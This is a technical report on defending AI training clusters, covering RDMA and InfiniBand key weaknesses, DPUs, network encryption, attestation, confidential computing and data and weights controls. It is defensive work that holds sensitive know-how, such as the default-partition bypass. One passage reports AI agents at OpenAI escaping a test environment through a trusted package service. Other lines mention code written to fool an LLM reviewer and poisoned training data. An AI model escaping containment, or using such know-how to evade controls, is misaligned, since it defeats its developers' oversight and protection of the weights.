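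In ordinary networking the kernel handles each packet, so it can check the packet against a firewall and write a line in a log. RDMA avoids this work. When one host writes into the memory of another, the sequence is roughly this:

1. A program on the receiving host asks to register a region of memory. The kernel fixes the region in place, and the network card records where it is and issues a number for it, the remote key or R_Key.
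2. The programs on both hosts create queue pairs. These are lists of transfers to send and receive, which the network card reads directly.
3. The two programs exchange their queue numbers, the address of the memory region and its R_Key.
4. The sending program puts a request in its queue, in effect "write these bytes at that address, using this key".
5. The sending card fetches the bytes from memory, cuts them into packets and transmits them.
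6. The receiving card checks the connection, the packet's sequence number and the R_Key. If they match, it writes the bytes into memory.

The kernel is involved only in the setup. A training job sets up its connections at the start and may then repeat the last three steps for weeks. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes GPUDirect RDMA, which lets compatible network cards read and write the accelerator's memory directly, without copying the data through the host's memory. Gradients can then cross the cluster without passing through either host's processor.

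The host can still refuse to set up a connection. Once connected, RDMA bypasses the operating system's access controls, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes. The host then has no natural point to check whether a given read is reasonable, and no record of it. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists such unauditable accesses among the main obstacles to building secure storage on RDMA. After a theft, investigators may know which hosts had a connection but have no way to learn what memory they read.

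The only remaining checks are in the network card, and they consist largely of comparing numbers. If a request has the right number, the card allows the transfer without identifying the person or job behind the request.

### Which protections researchers found missing

*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) argued that these memory keys were not really secret. An attacker could guess them, and could do so more easily if a storage system registered a few very large memory regions. Anyone with the right key and address could then read or overwrite the region. The paper left the design of working attacks to others.

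*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated unauthorised memory access and denial of service against RDMA systems. In a talk, Taranov (2021) reported ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight proposed mitigations, under four sets of assumptions about the attacker. The main missing protection was sender authentication. A network card that receives a packet with plausible numbers has no cryptographic proof of where it came from.

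The tool in *NeVerMore* (2022) let a local user without administrator rights inject packets into other programs' connections on the same network card. It worked on InfiniBand as well as RoCE, the version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet. The earlier injection tool in *ReDMArk* had worked only against RoCE, which made InfiniBand seem safer. The *NeVerMore* attack targeted a protocol for reaching remote disks over RDMA. In this attack, the card did not enforce the operating system's separation between users, on which containers also depend.

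Xing and Hsu summarise the earlier findings as weak authentication, easily bypassed access controls and no audit trail. Their 2022 work on a defence called Bedrock proposed putting security checks into programmable switches. This makes sense because a switch still handles every packet that no longer passes through the kernel, but it requires switches that an operator can program to run these checks.

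A tenant can also harm others on the same host without reading their data. A network card keeps details of recent connections and memory regions in a small cache, and has a limited number of processing units. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) showed that a malicious tenant in a container can exhaust the cache and processing units and slow the other tenants. Giving each tenant a virtual function, a slice of the card that looks like a separate card, does not prevent this attack, because the slices share a cache.

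*MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many queue pairs and memory regions each tenant may create. In its tests, an attack on the network card's cache reduced the victim's performance by 94.5 per cent without the limits and by 0.08 per cent with them, and the system scaled to 256 tenants. It checks requests only when a program creates a connection or memory region, so transfers stay fast. The design assumes that the provider manages the tenants' software environment. A tenant with root on a dedicated host could presumably remove the check, but this would not slow other tenants, because none share the host.

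Slowing another user's job does more harm in training than in most other workloads, because every accelerator in an all-reduce waits for the last one to contribute. An attack on a single host's network card can therefore hold up thousands of accelerators.

### InfiniBand's three administrative keys

All these attacks require network access to the victim. On an Ethernet back-end network, the operator can restrict that access with virtual networks, much as on the front end. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager discovers every device, gives it an address and decides which devices may communicate. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, hosts cannot choose which group of devices they belong to. The subnet manager resembles a policy decision point, with the switches and network cards as enforcement points.

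The subnet manager relies on several keys. Three of them matter most for separating tenants.

The partition key, or P_Key, determines which devices may communicate. It travels in each packet, and the receiving card or the neighbouring switch discards the packet if it has no matching key in its table. A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit shows whether the member is full (1) or limited (0). Two members can exchange packets if

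- their lower 15 bits are equal, and
- at least one of the two top bits is 1.

Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. This lets many hosts share a service without being able to reach one another.

The management key, or M_Key, protects the configuration of each port, including its table of partition keys. A device drops a configuration request that carries the wrong M_Key. Partitions depend on this check because partition keys apply to every kind of packet except those that configure the network. If no M_Key is set, a tenant with root access on a host may be able to send configuration packets and rewrite the tables.

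The M_Key also has protection levels. At level 0, a device answers requests for information without checking the key, and one of the answers contains the key. At level 1, the device still answers these requests but returns zero in place of the key. At level 2, which NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommend, the device checks the key on every command.

Key enforcement also has a time limit, so that a cluster can recover if its subnet manager fails. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the manager and waits for a response, for 60 seconds in the recommended settings. If none comes, the device stops enforcing the key so that a replacement manager can take control. An attacker who can stop the subnet manager from responding for a minute may therefore be able to take control of the device as well as cause a disruption.

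The subnet-administration key (SA_Key) protects the cluster's directory, which lists the devices that exist and how to reach them. A service called the subnet administrator answers queries about the directory, and it performs sensitive operations, such as adding or deleting a record, only for a requester with the SA_Key.

NVIDIA says these keys are access tokens and take no part in any cryptographic operation. A partition stops a neighbour's packets from arriving, but it does not encrypt traffic, so someone who taps a cable or controls a switch can read everything that passes. NVIDIA's announcement of new security settings for InfiniBand describes tenants in different partitions as "cryptographically and logically separated", but the separation is only logical.

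In the same announcement, NVIDIA acknowledges that customers underuse these features and that a small configuration error can break the separation between tenants. To address this, it offers ready-made profiles. One for multi-tenant clouds turns on partitions, and a "secured" version also protects all the management keys and limits how many management packets a host may send. Since the partition tables are only as safe as the M_Key, a provider whose tenants have root on their hosts should probably treat the secured version as the minimum.

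### Two tenants on one fabric

Suppose two tenants rent hosts on the same InfiniBand network, and the operator creates a partition for each tenant. The network also needs a default partition so that the subnet manager can communicate with every device. According to NVIDIA's guidelines, hosts are full members of the default partition unless the operator changes the setting.

| Device | A's partition | B's partition | Default partition, recommended | Default partition, unchanged |
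|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet manager | None | None | Full | Full |
| A1 and A2 | Full | None | Limited | Full |
| B1 and B2 | None | Full | Limited | Full |

With the recommended setting, A1 reaches A2 through A's partition. A1 and B1 share only the default partition, where both hold the key 0x7FFF. The lower 15 bits match, but the top bit is 0 in both keys, so the rules require any packet between them to be discarded.

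If the setting is left unchanged, both hold 0xFFFF in the default partition. Their top bits are now 1, so the packet arrives. The two private partitions are still correct, so an administrator who inspects only those will find nothing wrong, but A1 can bypass them through the default partition.

If B's hosts become limited members but A's remain full members, traffic still passes between them because one top bit is still 1. Even a single host left as a full member can communicate with every other host in the default partition. Every host therefore needs the correct setting, which is a good reason to make "limited" the default for new machines.

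To read B1's memory after reaching the host, A1 would still need a connection to a program on B1 and a valid R_Key. But research on RDMA suggests that these protections are weak against a determined attacker, and a list of a competitor's machines has some value even without access to their memory. Nanos and colleagues found this kind of fault at real providers and told one of them to delete the default partition key. NVIDIA recommends keeping the default partition and restricting its members, so that the manager can still reach the hosts.

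Partition memberships also have to change as tenants come and go. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* describes software that does this for a provider. Every 60 seconds by default, it compares the partitions each host should be in with those it is in, then adds or removes memberships, so it would normally correct a mistaken manual change in about a minute. When a tenant leaves, the software blocks the host from reuse until it has confirmed the removal. It also raises a security alert if a host is a full member of the default partition.

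The subnet manager still recognises a host by an identifier that the host's network card reports, so a compromised card could report another host's identifier. The manager isolates devices with duplicate identifiers, which prevents the impersonation but may also cut off the genuine host. NVIDIA's remedy is a fixed list of which identifier belongs on which switch port, and operators have to update it whenever they move a cable. Where tenants have root, NVIDIA also offers a setting in the card's firmware that blocks the host from sending management packets, and another that stops the tenant from reversing it.

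### An enforcement point in the network card

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The provider can put firewall rules and virtual networks on the DPU instead of in the host's kernel, so an intruder who gains root on the host does not control the rules for traffic through the card. In zero-trust terms, the DPU is a policy enforcement point directly next to the host, and it can enforce the rules without taking processor time from the training job.

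Most supercomputer file systems have no second check once an intruder controls a host, and the DPU could also supply one. Newburn proposed giving the storage credentials to the DPU, which NVIDIA regards as more trustworthy than the host. The scheduler tells the DPU which users have jobs on that host, and the DPU connects to the file servers only on behalf of those users. A rogue root user on the host could still read the files of people whose jobs run there, but not anyone else's.

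Whether any of this works depends on the DPU's mode. NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs run in host-trusted mode by default but can also run in zero-trust mode. In host-trusted mode, the host's administrator can restart the DPU or install a new operating system on it through RShim, a private connection to the DPU's processor. This suits a company that owns both the host and the card, because its own staff are the administrators.

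A provider that rents out whole machines usually gives the tenant root, which makes the tenant the host's administrator. NVIDIA trusts the host's administrator by default, but here that is the party the provider wants to contain. A tenant could replace the software that enforces the provider's rules. Nanos and colleagues make this argument, and in an early check of a few providers they found the connection open on at least one host.

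A DPU's operating system is stored on the card, so a tenant's changes to it remain after the provider wipes and reinstalls the host. The next customer may then receive a machine whose firewall the previous customer still controls. Zero-trust mode closes RShim and prevents the host from changing the card's firmware or taking control of its ports. Nanos and colleagues also advise providers to reinstall the DPU between tenants.

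A DPU protects only the traffic that goes through it. NVIDIA's standard designs use BlueField-3 cards for the front-end network and storage, according to the same article. In a cluster built that way, the back-end network still depends on its partitions and keys.

### Encrypting the back-end network

Partitions, virtual networks and DPUs control where packets can go. Encryption protects a packet's contents if it reaches the wrong machine or someone copies it on the way, and authenticated encryption also lets the receiver detect packets that an attacker has forged or altered. Neither RoCE nor InfiniBand's system of keys provides encryption. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), NIST's draft security guide for supercomputers, accepted that encrypting internal traffic might not yet be practical and suggested private networks with no outside route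 instead. The draft also noted that a system with several tenants might need its own overlay.

Broadcom (2026), a talk on AI networks, lists several ways to encrypt traffic on Ethernet networks. MACsec encrypts traffic on each cable separately, and the switch at the end decrypts each packet before sending it on, so a compromised switch can read it. PSP, which Google published in 2022, and the security layer of Ultra Ethernet encrypt data from one network card to another, so the switches in between can't read it.

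Ultra Ethernet is a new standard for AI and supercomputer networks. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which has more than 100 member companies, published the current version, 1.0.3, in July 2026. The standard's security layer is optional. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that the layer treats switches as untrusted and encrypts with 256-bit AES-GCM, a widely used method that also detects tampering.

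Cards that are allowed to communicate form a secure domain and share one key, from which they can derive others. A management service distributes the key and replaces it when members join or leave. Sharing a key scales well, since a cluster of 10,000 cards would otherwise need a key for each of about 50 million pairs. However, anyone who extracts the domain key from one card may be able to read traffic throughout the domain. The design lets an operator limit this risk by giving each job its own domain.

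The design limits a key to between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on how cautious the security assumptions are. A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 400 gigabits per second transmits about 12 million packets each second, so it would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes. Key replacement therefore has to be automatic, and the specification includes a way for cards to derive new keys as the packet count rises.

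The security layer uses some bandwidth because it adds a header of 12 or 16 bytes and a 16-byte tag to each packet. This adds at most 0.8 per cent to a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data and up to 50 per cent to one carrying 64 bytes, but training traffic consists mostly of large transfers. Throughput will fall further if the card's encryption circuits cannot keep pace with the link, and the design paper reports no measurements showing that they can.

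Existing measurements show that encryption can greatly slow RDMA traffic when the hardware can't keep up. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) encrypted RDMA traffic inside a programmable switch without encryption circuits. Unencrypted RDMA between their two test machines reached 37.2 gigabits per second in a pilot test, while the best result with encryption was 1.9 gigabits per second.

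The switch encrypted data in 16-byte blocks and each block had to go through it ten times, so a 128-byte packet needed 80 passes and a 4,096-byte packet would need 2,560. At 256 bytes, the switch was already losing 18 per cent of packets under a very light load.

The two throughput figures come from different tests, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The encryption method was also weak. It turned identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, which reveals patterns, and it protected only against eavesdropping, leaving protection against forged and replayed packets for later work. Bångsbo and colleagues present the result as evidence that encryption in a switch is feasible, but for a training cluster it is better evidence for putting encryption circuits in the network card.

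Encryption between accelerators inside a protected system is a separate case with its own overhead. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four accelerators took 8.68 times as long on average, and 3.03 times as long after tuning. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on newer hardware, the overhead grows with the share of time the accelerators spend exchanging data. Neither result shows how much encrypting a back-end network would slow training.

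### When slower communication lengthens a training run

Accelerators can start sending the gradients for one part of a model while still calculating those for another, so a loss of bandwidth does not slow training by the same percentage.

A training step might have 1.0 second of computation and 0.5 seconds of communication, of which 0.4 seconds overlaps with the computation. Only the other 0.1 seconds adds to the total, so the step takes 1.10 seconds. If encryption reduces the bandwidth by 10 per cent, the communication takes 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.556 seconds. If the overlap stays at 0.4 seconds, communication adds 0.156 seconds and the step takes about 1.16 seconds, or 5 per cent longer.

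The table applies the same step to a run that would take 30 days without encryption. The figures are illustrative, and the last row uses the ratio between the two results from Bångsbo and colleagues.

| Effect of encryption | Communication | Whole step | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 s | 1.100 s | 30 days |
| 32 extra bytes on each 4,096-byte packet | 0.504 s | 1.104 s | 30 days and 3 hours |
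| Bandwidth falls by 10 per cent | 0.556 s | 1.156 s | 31.5 days |
| Bandwidth falls from 37.2 to 1.9 gigabits per second | 9.8 s | 10.4 s | 283 days |

An operator would hardly notice the second row. The third takes an extra day and a half on every accelerator in the cluster, which is expensive on a large run but perhaps acceptable for a model valuable enough to steal, while nobody would accept the fourth.

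The slowdown depends as much on how much communication can overlap with computation as on the bandwidth. If the computation in this example could overlap with another 0.056 seconds of communication, the 10 per cent loss would not lengthen the step. If no further overlap were possible, any added delay would lengthen the step by the same amount. The same encryption can therefore slow one model considerably and another not at all on the same cluster, so an operator has to measure its effect with the actual job and scale.

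## Verifying hardware and protecting data in use

Partitions and encrypted links depend on the machines at each end running the software their owner installed. An intruder who has replaced a host's firmware, the low-level software stored on its chips and circuit boards, can still present a valid certificate and copy whatever the job decrypts. Attestation checks the machine itself by having the hardware sign evidence of the firmware and software it is running, which a separate server then accepts or rejects.

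### From a key in the chip to a key for the checkpoint

Suppose an encrypted checkpoint is in storage and a host needs the decryption key to restart a run. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how an accelerator proves its identity, and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the host then obtains the key. Together they give this sequence:

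1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the accelerator. Software cannot change it, and every later check depends on it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The hardware also records measurements, which are short numbers computed from the firmware and settings that change if anyone alters them. The host's processor does the same for the virtual machine that will run the job.
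3. A program in the virtual machine, the attestation agent, asks a key broker outside the host for the checkpoint's key.
4. The agent collects signed reports from the processor and the accelerators and sends them to the broker.
5. The broker forwards them to an attestation service, which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It may pass the accelerators' reports to a checking service that NVIDIA runs.
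6. If everything matches, the broker releases the key and the virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint inside protected memory. Otherwise the host gets no key.

In zero-trust terms, the attestation service is a policy decision point for machines. Tying its decision to a decryption key has an advantage over an ordinary gateway, because a host that bypasses the check gets only an encrypted file.

The list of approved values needs regular maintenance. A firmware update changes the measurements, so an operator who updates 1,000 hosts but not the list will lock them all out. If old values stay on the list, an attacker may be able to install an old signed version with a known flaw and still pass verification.

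### What a valid report does not prove

A valid report shows that genuine hardware started with approved code, but approved code can have bugs. If an attacker exploits one after the job starts, the next report may look the same, because the measurements cover what the machine loaded and not everything that has happened in its memory since.

NVIDIA lists application bugs among the risks its design does not cover. The operator of the machines can still refuse to start a job or can stop it halfway, and applications have to protect their own network traffic and storage. Stolen accounts are another gap, since a thief with a researcher's login can run an approved program on an uncompromised machine.

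A customer who accepts an attestation report also has to trust NVIDIA for the key and the firmware, and sometimes for the service that checks them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced together how the system works from scattered disclosures, because only the kernel module was open source. It offers reasoned speculation about the parts the researchers could not test. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

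### Confidential computing on one host

Encrypting storage and network traffic protects data only until a program uses it, because the data then normally sits unencrypted in memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the host's operator during processing.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that create confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, so an administrator with root on the host cannot read that memory. This protects tenants from the provider, while a DPU in zero-trust mode keeps tenants from changing the provider's rules.

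An accelerator cannot read that encrypted memory directly, so data goes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary shared memory that holds only encrypted copies. The sender encrypts the data and puts it there, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it. Each message also has a counter value, so the receiver rejects any message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode also limits the baseboard management controller to basic health readings from the accelerator. It disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, since an attacker could use the counters to infer what a program is doing. Without the counters, engineers lose a useful tool for finding out why a job is slow.

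Verma and Drean (2026) explain in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the accelerator's own memory is not encrypted. Calculations therefore run at almost full speed, and nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data and commands.

The reliance on virtual machines suits frontier AI companies poorly, because they generally rent whole physical machines. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" for these companies, but this is a vendor's description of its own product.

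### From eight accelerators to thousands

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on accelerators with its Hopper generation. A Hopper host can give all eight of its accelerators to one confidential virtual machine, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. NVIDIA promoted this mode as a way to get full eight-accelerator performance. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight accelerators.

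Blackwell also removes the need to trust the switch chips that connect the accelerators. This improves security, but the switches can no longer add up the gradients in an all-reduce because the numbers are encrypted. The accelerators have to do the additions instead, which takes more of their time and more bandwidth.

Moving data between hosts is harder. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data has to go from one accelerator to its host's processor, across the network to the other host's processor, and then to the second accelerator. The job must also encrypt the data before sending it over the network.

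The benchmark did not measure training across hosts, but another of its results suggests how large the slowdown could be. Encrypted transfers between the processor and one accelerator ran at about 10 gigabytes per second, largely because a single processor core does the encryption. A 400-gigabit network link can carry 50 gigabytes per second. If communication ran at a fifth of its normal speed, the illustrative training step used earlier would take 3.1 seconds instead of 1.1, and a 30-day run would take about 85 days. This estimate is rough and probably pessimistic for many jobs, because much of their traffic stays inside each host.

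A newer standard, TDISP, would let accelerators and network cards exchange encrypted data directly with the confidential virtual machine, which would remove the bounce buffer. Every device on the path has to support it, and in June 2026 hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the benchmarked system.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's latest generation, Rubin, extends encryption to a whole rack, which holds 72 accelerators in the NVL72 model. NVIDIA claims performance comparable to unencrypted operation. A training run on thousands of accelerators would still have to send data between racks.

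### What confidential computing costs

The table shows the measured throughput lost when training on one host. The B200 figures come from the same Blackwell benchmark and the others from Verma and Drean. The benchmark reported how much longer each step took, so its figures are converted here to lost throughput. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell accelerators, while the H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation. "Adapter only" means training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged.

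| Hardware | Training job | Throughput lost | A 30-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B200 | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 10% | 33 days |
| 8 × B200 | Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 12% | 34 days |
| 8 × B200 | The same dense model, 8-bit numbers | 19% | 37 days |
| 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% | 38 days |
| 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, adapter only | 30% | 43 days |
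| 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% | 37 days |
| 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, adapter only | 32% | 44 days |

These measurements are independent of NVIDIA, but both teams work for companies that sell confidential AI services. They have a commercial reason to report low overhead, which makes the losses of up to a third more believable. Verma and Drean ran each training job only once in each mode, so small differences between rows may not be meaningful. The slowdowns are still far smaller than the eightfold one in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*.

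The two teams disagree about the cause of the training slowdown. The B200 benchmark attributes all of it to encrypted communication between accelerators. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, where NVLink traffic isn't encrypted. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from setting up each exchange rather than encrypting the data. Starting a calculation on the accelerator also takes three to four times as long on Blackwell. These delays help explain why adapter training slows more, since each step has less computation to hide them.

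Encryption may matter more for large transfers. The B200 benchmark lists a 10 per cent loss of all-reduce bandwidth, but its figures show a drop from 185 gigabytes per second without protection to 156 with it, which is a loss of 16 per cent.

Protection can slow inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, much less than it slows training. In July 2026 NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claimed that protected inference on Blackwell keeps 98 per cent of normal performance. The Blackwell benchmark results are broadly consistent with this, with losses of about 1.5 per cent on four B200s and 3 per cent on eight when the software was well configured. On a single B200, standard software lost 34 to 39 per cent. It waited for each new piece of text to reach the processor before starting the next, and a software patch largely removed this delay. These inference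 figures should not be used to budget for training.

Results from older hardware are mainly of historical interest. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one Hopper accelerator at a fixed rate of requests. Throughput fell by 15 per cent for a small model and 17 per cent for a larger one. (The paper's own figures are 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the difference by the lower throughput.)

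### The SL5 draft and NVIDIA's account

In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five security levels for AI developers. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026, argues that current accelerators fall short of SL5 even on an air-gapped network.

Their first criticism is that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell depend on the protection in the host's processor. NVIDIA's white paper confirms that confidential mode needs a processor with TDX or SEV. If an attacker defeats that protection, the data on the accelerator may be exposed too. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory and to block the host even when an intruder has full privileges on it.

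The draft's claim that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the connections between the processor, its memory and the accelerator to read the traffic, but exclude sophisticated ones. The draft's concern still applies to the accelerator's cores and memory, where data is unencrypted. The draft calls for tamper protection there that might erase the data when it detects an attack.

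Even if the accelerator runs only approved operations, a compromised host could combine them harmfully, which the draft calls a composition attack. For example, the host could use one operation to copy weights into an output area and another to send that area out. To counter this, the accelerator could check the order of operations as well as each operation. Another remedy is to merge many operations into a few large programs that reviewers have checked for leaks.

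Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware features take years to develop and do not settle whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Rubin's encryption covers more accelerators than Blackwell's, but that alone does not change which component controls access to the memory.

### Resetting a host between tenants

When a tenant returns a rented machine, the provider may erase its disks and install a fresh operating system. This does not touch the firmware of the DPU, the baseboard management controller, ordinary network cards or the accelerators, which is stored outside the host's disks.

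The management controller matters most, because an attacker who has altered it could tamper with the new operating system soon after the provider installs it.

A complete reset therefore has to cover all of these parts:

| Part | What may survive a disk wipe | What the provider needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Altered firmware, added accounts | Reinstall the firmware, replace accounts and passwords |
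| Motherboard firmware | Code that runs before the operating system, changed boot settings | Install a signed copy, restore the settings and certificates |
| Network card or DPU | Altered firmware, operating system or firewall rules | Reinstall the firmware and the operating system |
| Accelerators | Changed settings, data left in memory | Reset them, clear the memory, check the firmware by attestation |
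| Disks | The drives' own altered firmware | Check or reinstall it, as well as erasing the data |

The provider should start with the management controller, since it can change other components, and should use a connection that the tenant never controlled. An altered component may falsely report that it has accepted new firmware, so the last step should be attestation based on a key in the hardware, where the component supports it. The host should receive the next tenant's network settings and keys only after this step.

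Confidential mode makes part of this easier because the accelerator destroys its temporary encryption keys when it resets, but this does not clean an altered network card. Nanos and colleagues found that providers that don't install firmware and operating systems automatically tend to pass machines from one tenant to the next without rebuilding them. A machine also earns nothing during a full reset, so providers have a financial reason to skip steps.

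### When one host in a large job fails

Suppose a 30-day run uses 1,024 accelerators in 128 hosts. The run is split into consecutive 24-hour jobs, as on Isambard-AI. The operator resets and attests every host before each job and releases the decryption key only to those that pass. On day 12, 127 hosts pass, but one fails because its measurement is not on the approved list.

An accelerator may fail attestation because an intruder changed its firmware, but the cause can also be harmless. For example, NVIDIA repairs some Hopper accelerators by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the accelerator's measurements, and with some driver versions a healthy machine then fails attestation. The operator can't tell from the failure alone whether the cause is harmless.

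The table assumes that replacing a host takes half an hour and investigating it takes six.

| Response | Accelerator-hours lost | If the host is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the host and begin day 12 | 512 | The intruder loses this host, but any changes made to the model on day 11 remain |
| Replace the host and repeat day 11 | 25,088 | The run also discards the changes made on day 11 |
| Pause the whole job to investigate | 6,144 | No host can leak or alter the model during the pause |
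| Continue with the failed host | 0 | The intruder can read and alter the model for another day |

To continue with the host that just failed its check, the operator would have to override the key broker and give it the key. The host may hold only part of the model at any moment, but in some training methods every host receives all the weights in turn. The failed host's gradients also affect every other host's copy of the weights through the all-reduce.

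Pausing is the most cautious response if the attack may have spread, but it means that anyone who can make one host fail attestation can leave the other 1,016 accelerators idle.

False alarms also become more common as clusters grow. If one check in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason, daily checks on 128 hosts will produce about 0.4 false alarms in 30 days. On 2,500 hosts they will produce seven or eight, and pausing the run for six hours each time would delay it by almost two days.

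Replacing the host is usually the best choice if the operator has a verified spare. Without one, the job has to run on 127 hosts, which may mean changing how the software divides the model. The operator can isolate the failed host for investigation and keep the checkpoint from the start of day 11 while the run continues. If a memory repair caused the failure, nothing more is lost. The investigation still needs to be quick, because if the cause was an intruder, the operator has to return to that checkpoint and lose all the work since. Returning to the checkpoint also doesn't undo the theft of anything the intruder copied on day 11.

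Pausing makes more sense when several hosts fail at once without an obvious cause such as a recent firmware update. The choice is harder when a host fails a check mid-job, because it already has the key in memory and refusing it a new one has no effect until the operator stops the program.

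## Controlling what enters and leaves the cluster

A host can pass attestation and still run a harmful program that arrived through an approved route. Training clusters constantly take in software packages, container images, research code and training data. They also send data out, and any outgoing connection might carry stolen weights.

### Software packages

A training program may depend on hundreds of open-source packages by authors the operator doesn't know. If each host downloaded them directly, each would need an internet connection. The operator can instead run an internal package service that fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies for use inside the cluster.

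The service can scan each package for known flaws. It can also hold back new releases for a few days, because other users often discover a malicious release soon after it appears. Each project lists the exact package versions it needs, each with a hash (a short number computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file). The installer rejects any package whose hash doesn't match.

A matching hash proves only that the file is the one on the list. If an attacker took over an author's account and published a harmful version before a researcher added that version to the list, the hash will still match. Scanners miss flaws that nobody has reported yet, and a waiting period also delays urgent fixes.

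The package service is a target because every machine inside the cluster trusts it and it can reach the outside. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, AI agents being tested at OpenAI in July 2026 escaped a research environment through a shared package service that the environment trusted. TechTarget also reports that the research firm Forrester recommends isolating package infrastructure. One way to do this is to split the service in two. A machine outside the boundary downloads and checks packages, then sends approved files to a copy of the service inside that has no route to the internet. An intruder who takes over the inside copy can still tamper with packages but can't use it to reach the internet.

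### Container images and research code

A build server assembles a container image from reviewed code and approved packages, then signs it together with a record of what went into it. Anthropic says in its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that it verifies such signatures using SLSA, a public framework for securing software builds. On a Kubernetes cluster, an admission controller examines each request to start a container and can reject any image without a valid signature.

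A container image's signature covers the image as it left the build server, so an intruder who controls that server can make it sign a harmful image. The signature also doesn't cover anything the container loads after it starts, and many training jobs start from a standard image and then read the researcher's own scripts from a shared file system. A typical Slurm cluster has no admission controller, so users can run any program they can copy into their home directories.

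Checks on research code have to begin before it reaches the cluster, where researchers store and review it. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every recorded change, extra reviews for some changes, and a designated team for the critical files. A signature shows whose key was used to approve a change, so an intruder on the code server can't forge changes in a researcher's name. It gives less protection against an intruder who can use the key on the researcher's laptop.

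Reviewers can miss a harmful change because small edits to training scripts are a normal part of research. An edit that doubles the weight of one data source, for example, might be an experiment or sabotage. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine changes. This saves time, but Thiergart and colleagues warn in their SL5 draft that attackers may write code designed to deceive a language model reviewing it.

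### Training data

The SL5 draft has the strictest rules for training data. All outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors there scan it for poisoned examples and other content meant to manipulate a model. Data that passes can move inside, while people review all or a sample of what the detectors flag. The operator records which detector version screened each item so staff can rescreen old data when the detectors improve.

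Under this arrangement, people mostly see what a detector already suspects, so a poisoned example that looks ordinary gets through. People can't read everything. RAND (2024) mentions a rumour that the training data for GPT-4 exceeded 10 TB. If that were all plain text at about six bytes a word, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 12,000 years to read it.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and they list reliable detection as an open question. Staging is still worthwhile because it gives the operator a fixed copy to hash, so nobody can alter the data unnoticed between screening and the training run. The hash doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when it was hashed.

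### Who can read weights and checkpoints

Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings all need direct access to the weights, but few people do. RAND points out that most uses don't require free access to read the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. A researcher might send test questions to a service and receive the answers, or choose settings for a fine-tuning job that the service then runs, without needing a copy of the weights.

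Encryption limits what someone with access to the storage can take. The storage system encrypts each checkpoint with a separate key. A key broker like the one described earlier holds a master key that encrypts the checkpoint keys, and it decrypts a checkpoint's key only for an approved job on a host that passes attestation. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference lists limits on access by the provider's operators among the guarantees a service needs.

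Encrypting checkpoints mainly reduces the number of places from which a thief can steal the weights. Someone who copies the storage disks gets only encrypted data, but someone with access to a host where a job has already unlocked the checkpoint can still take the weights.

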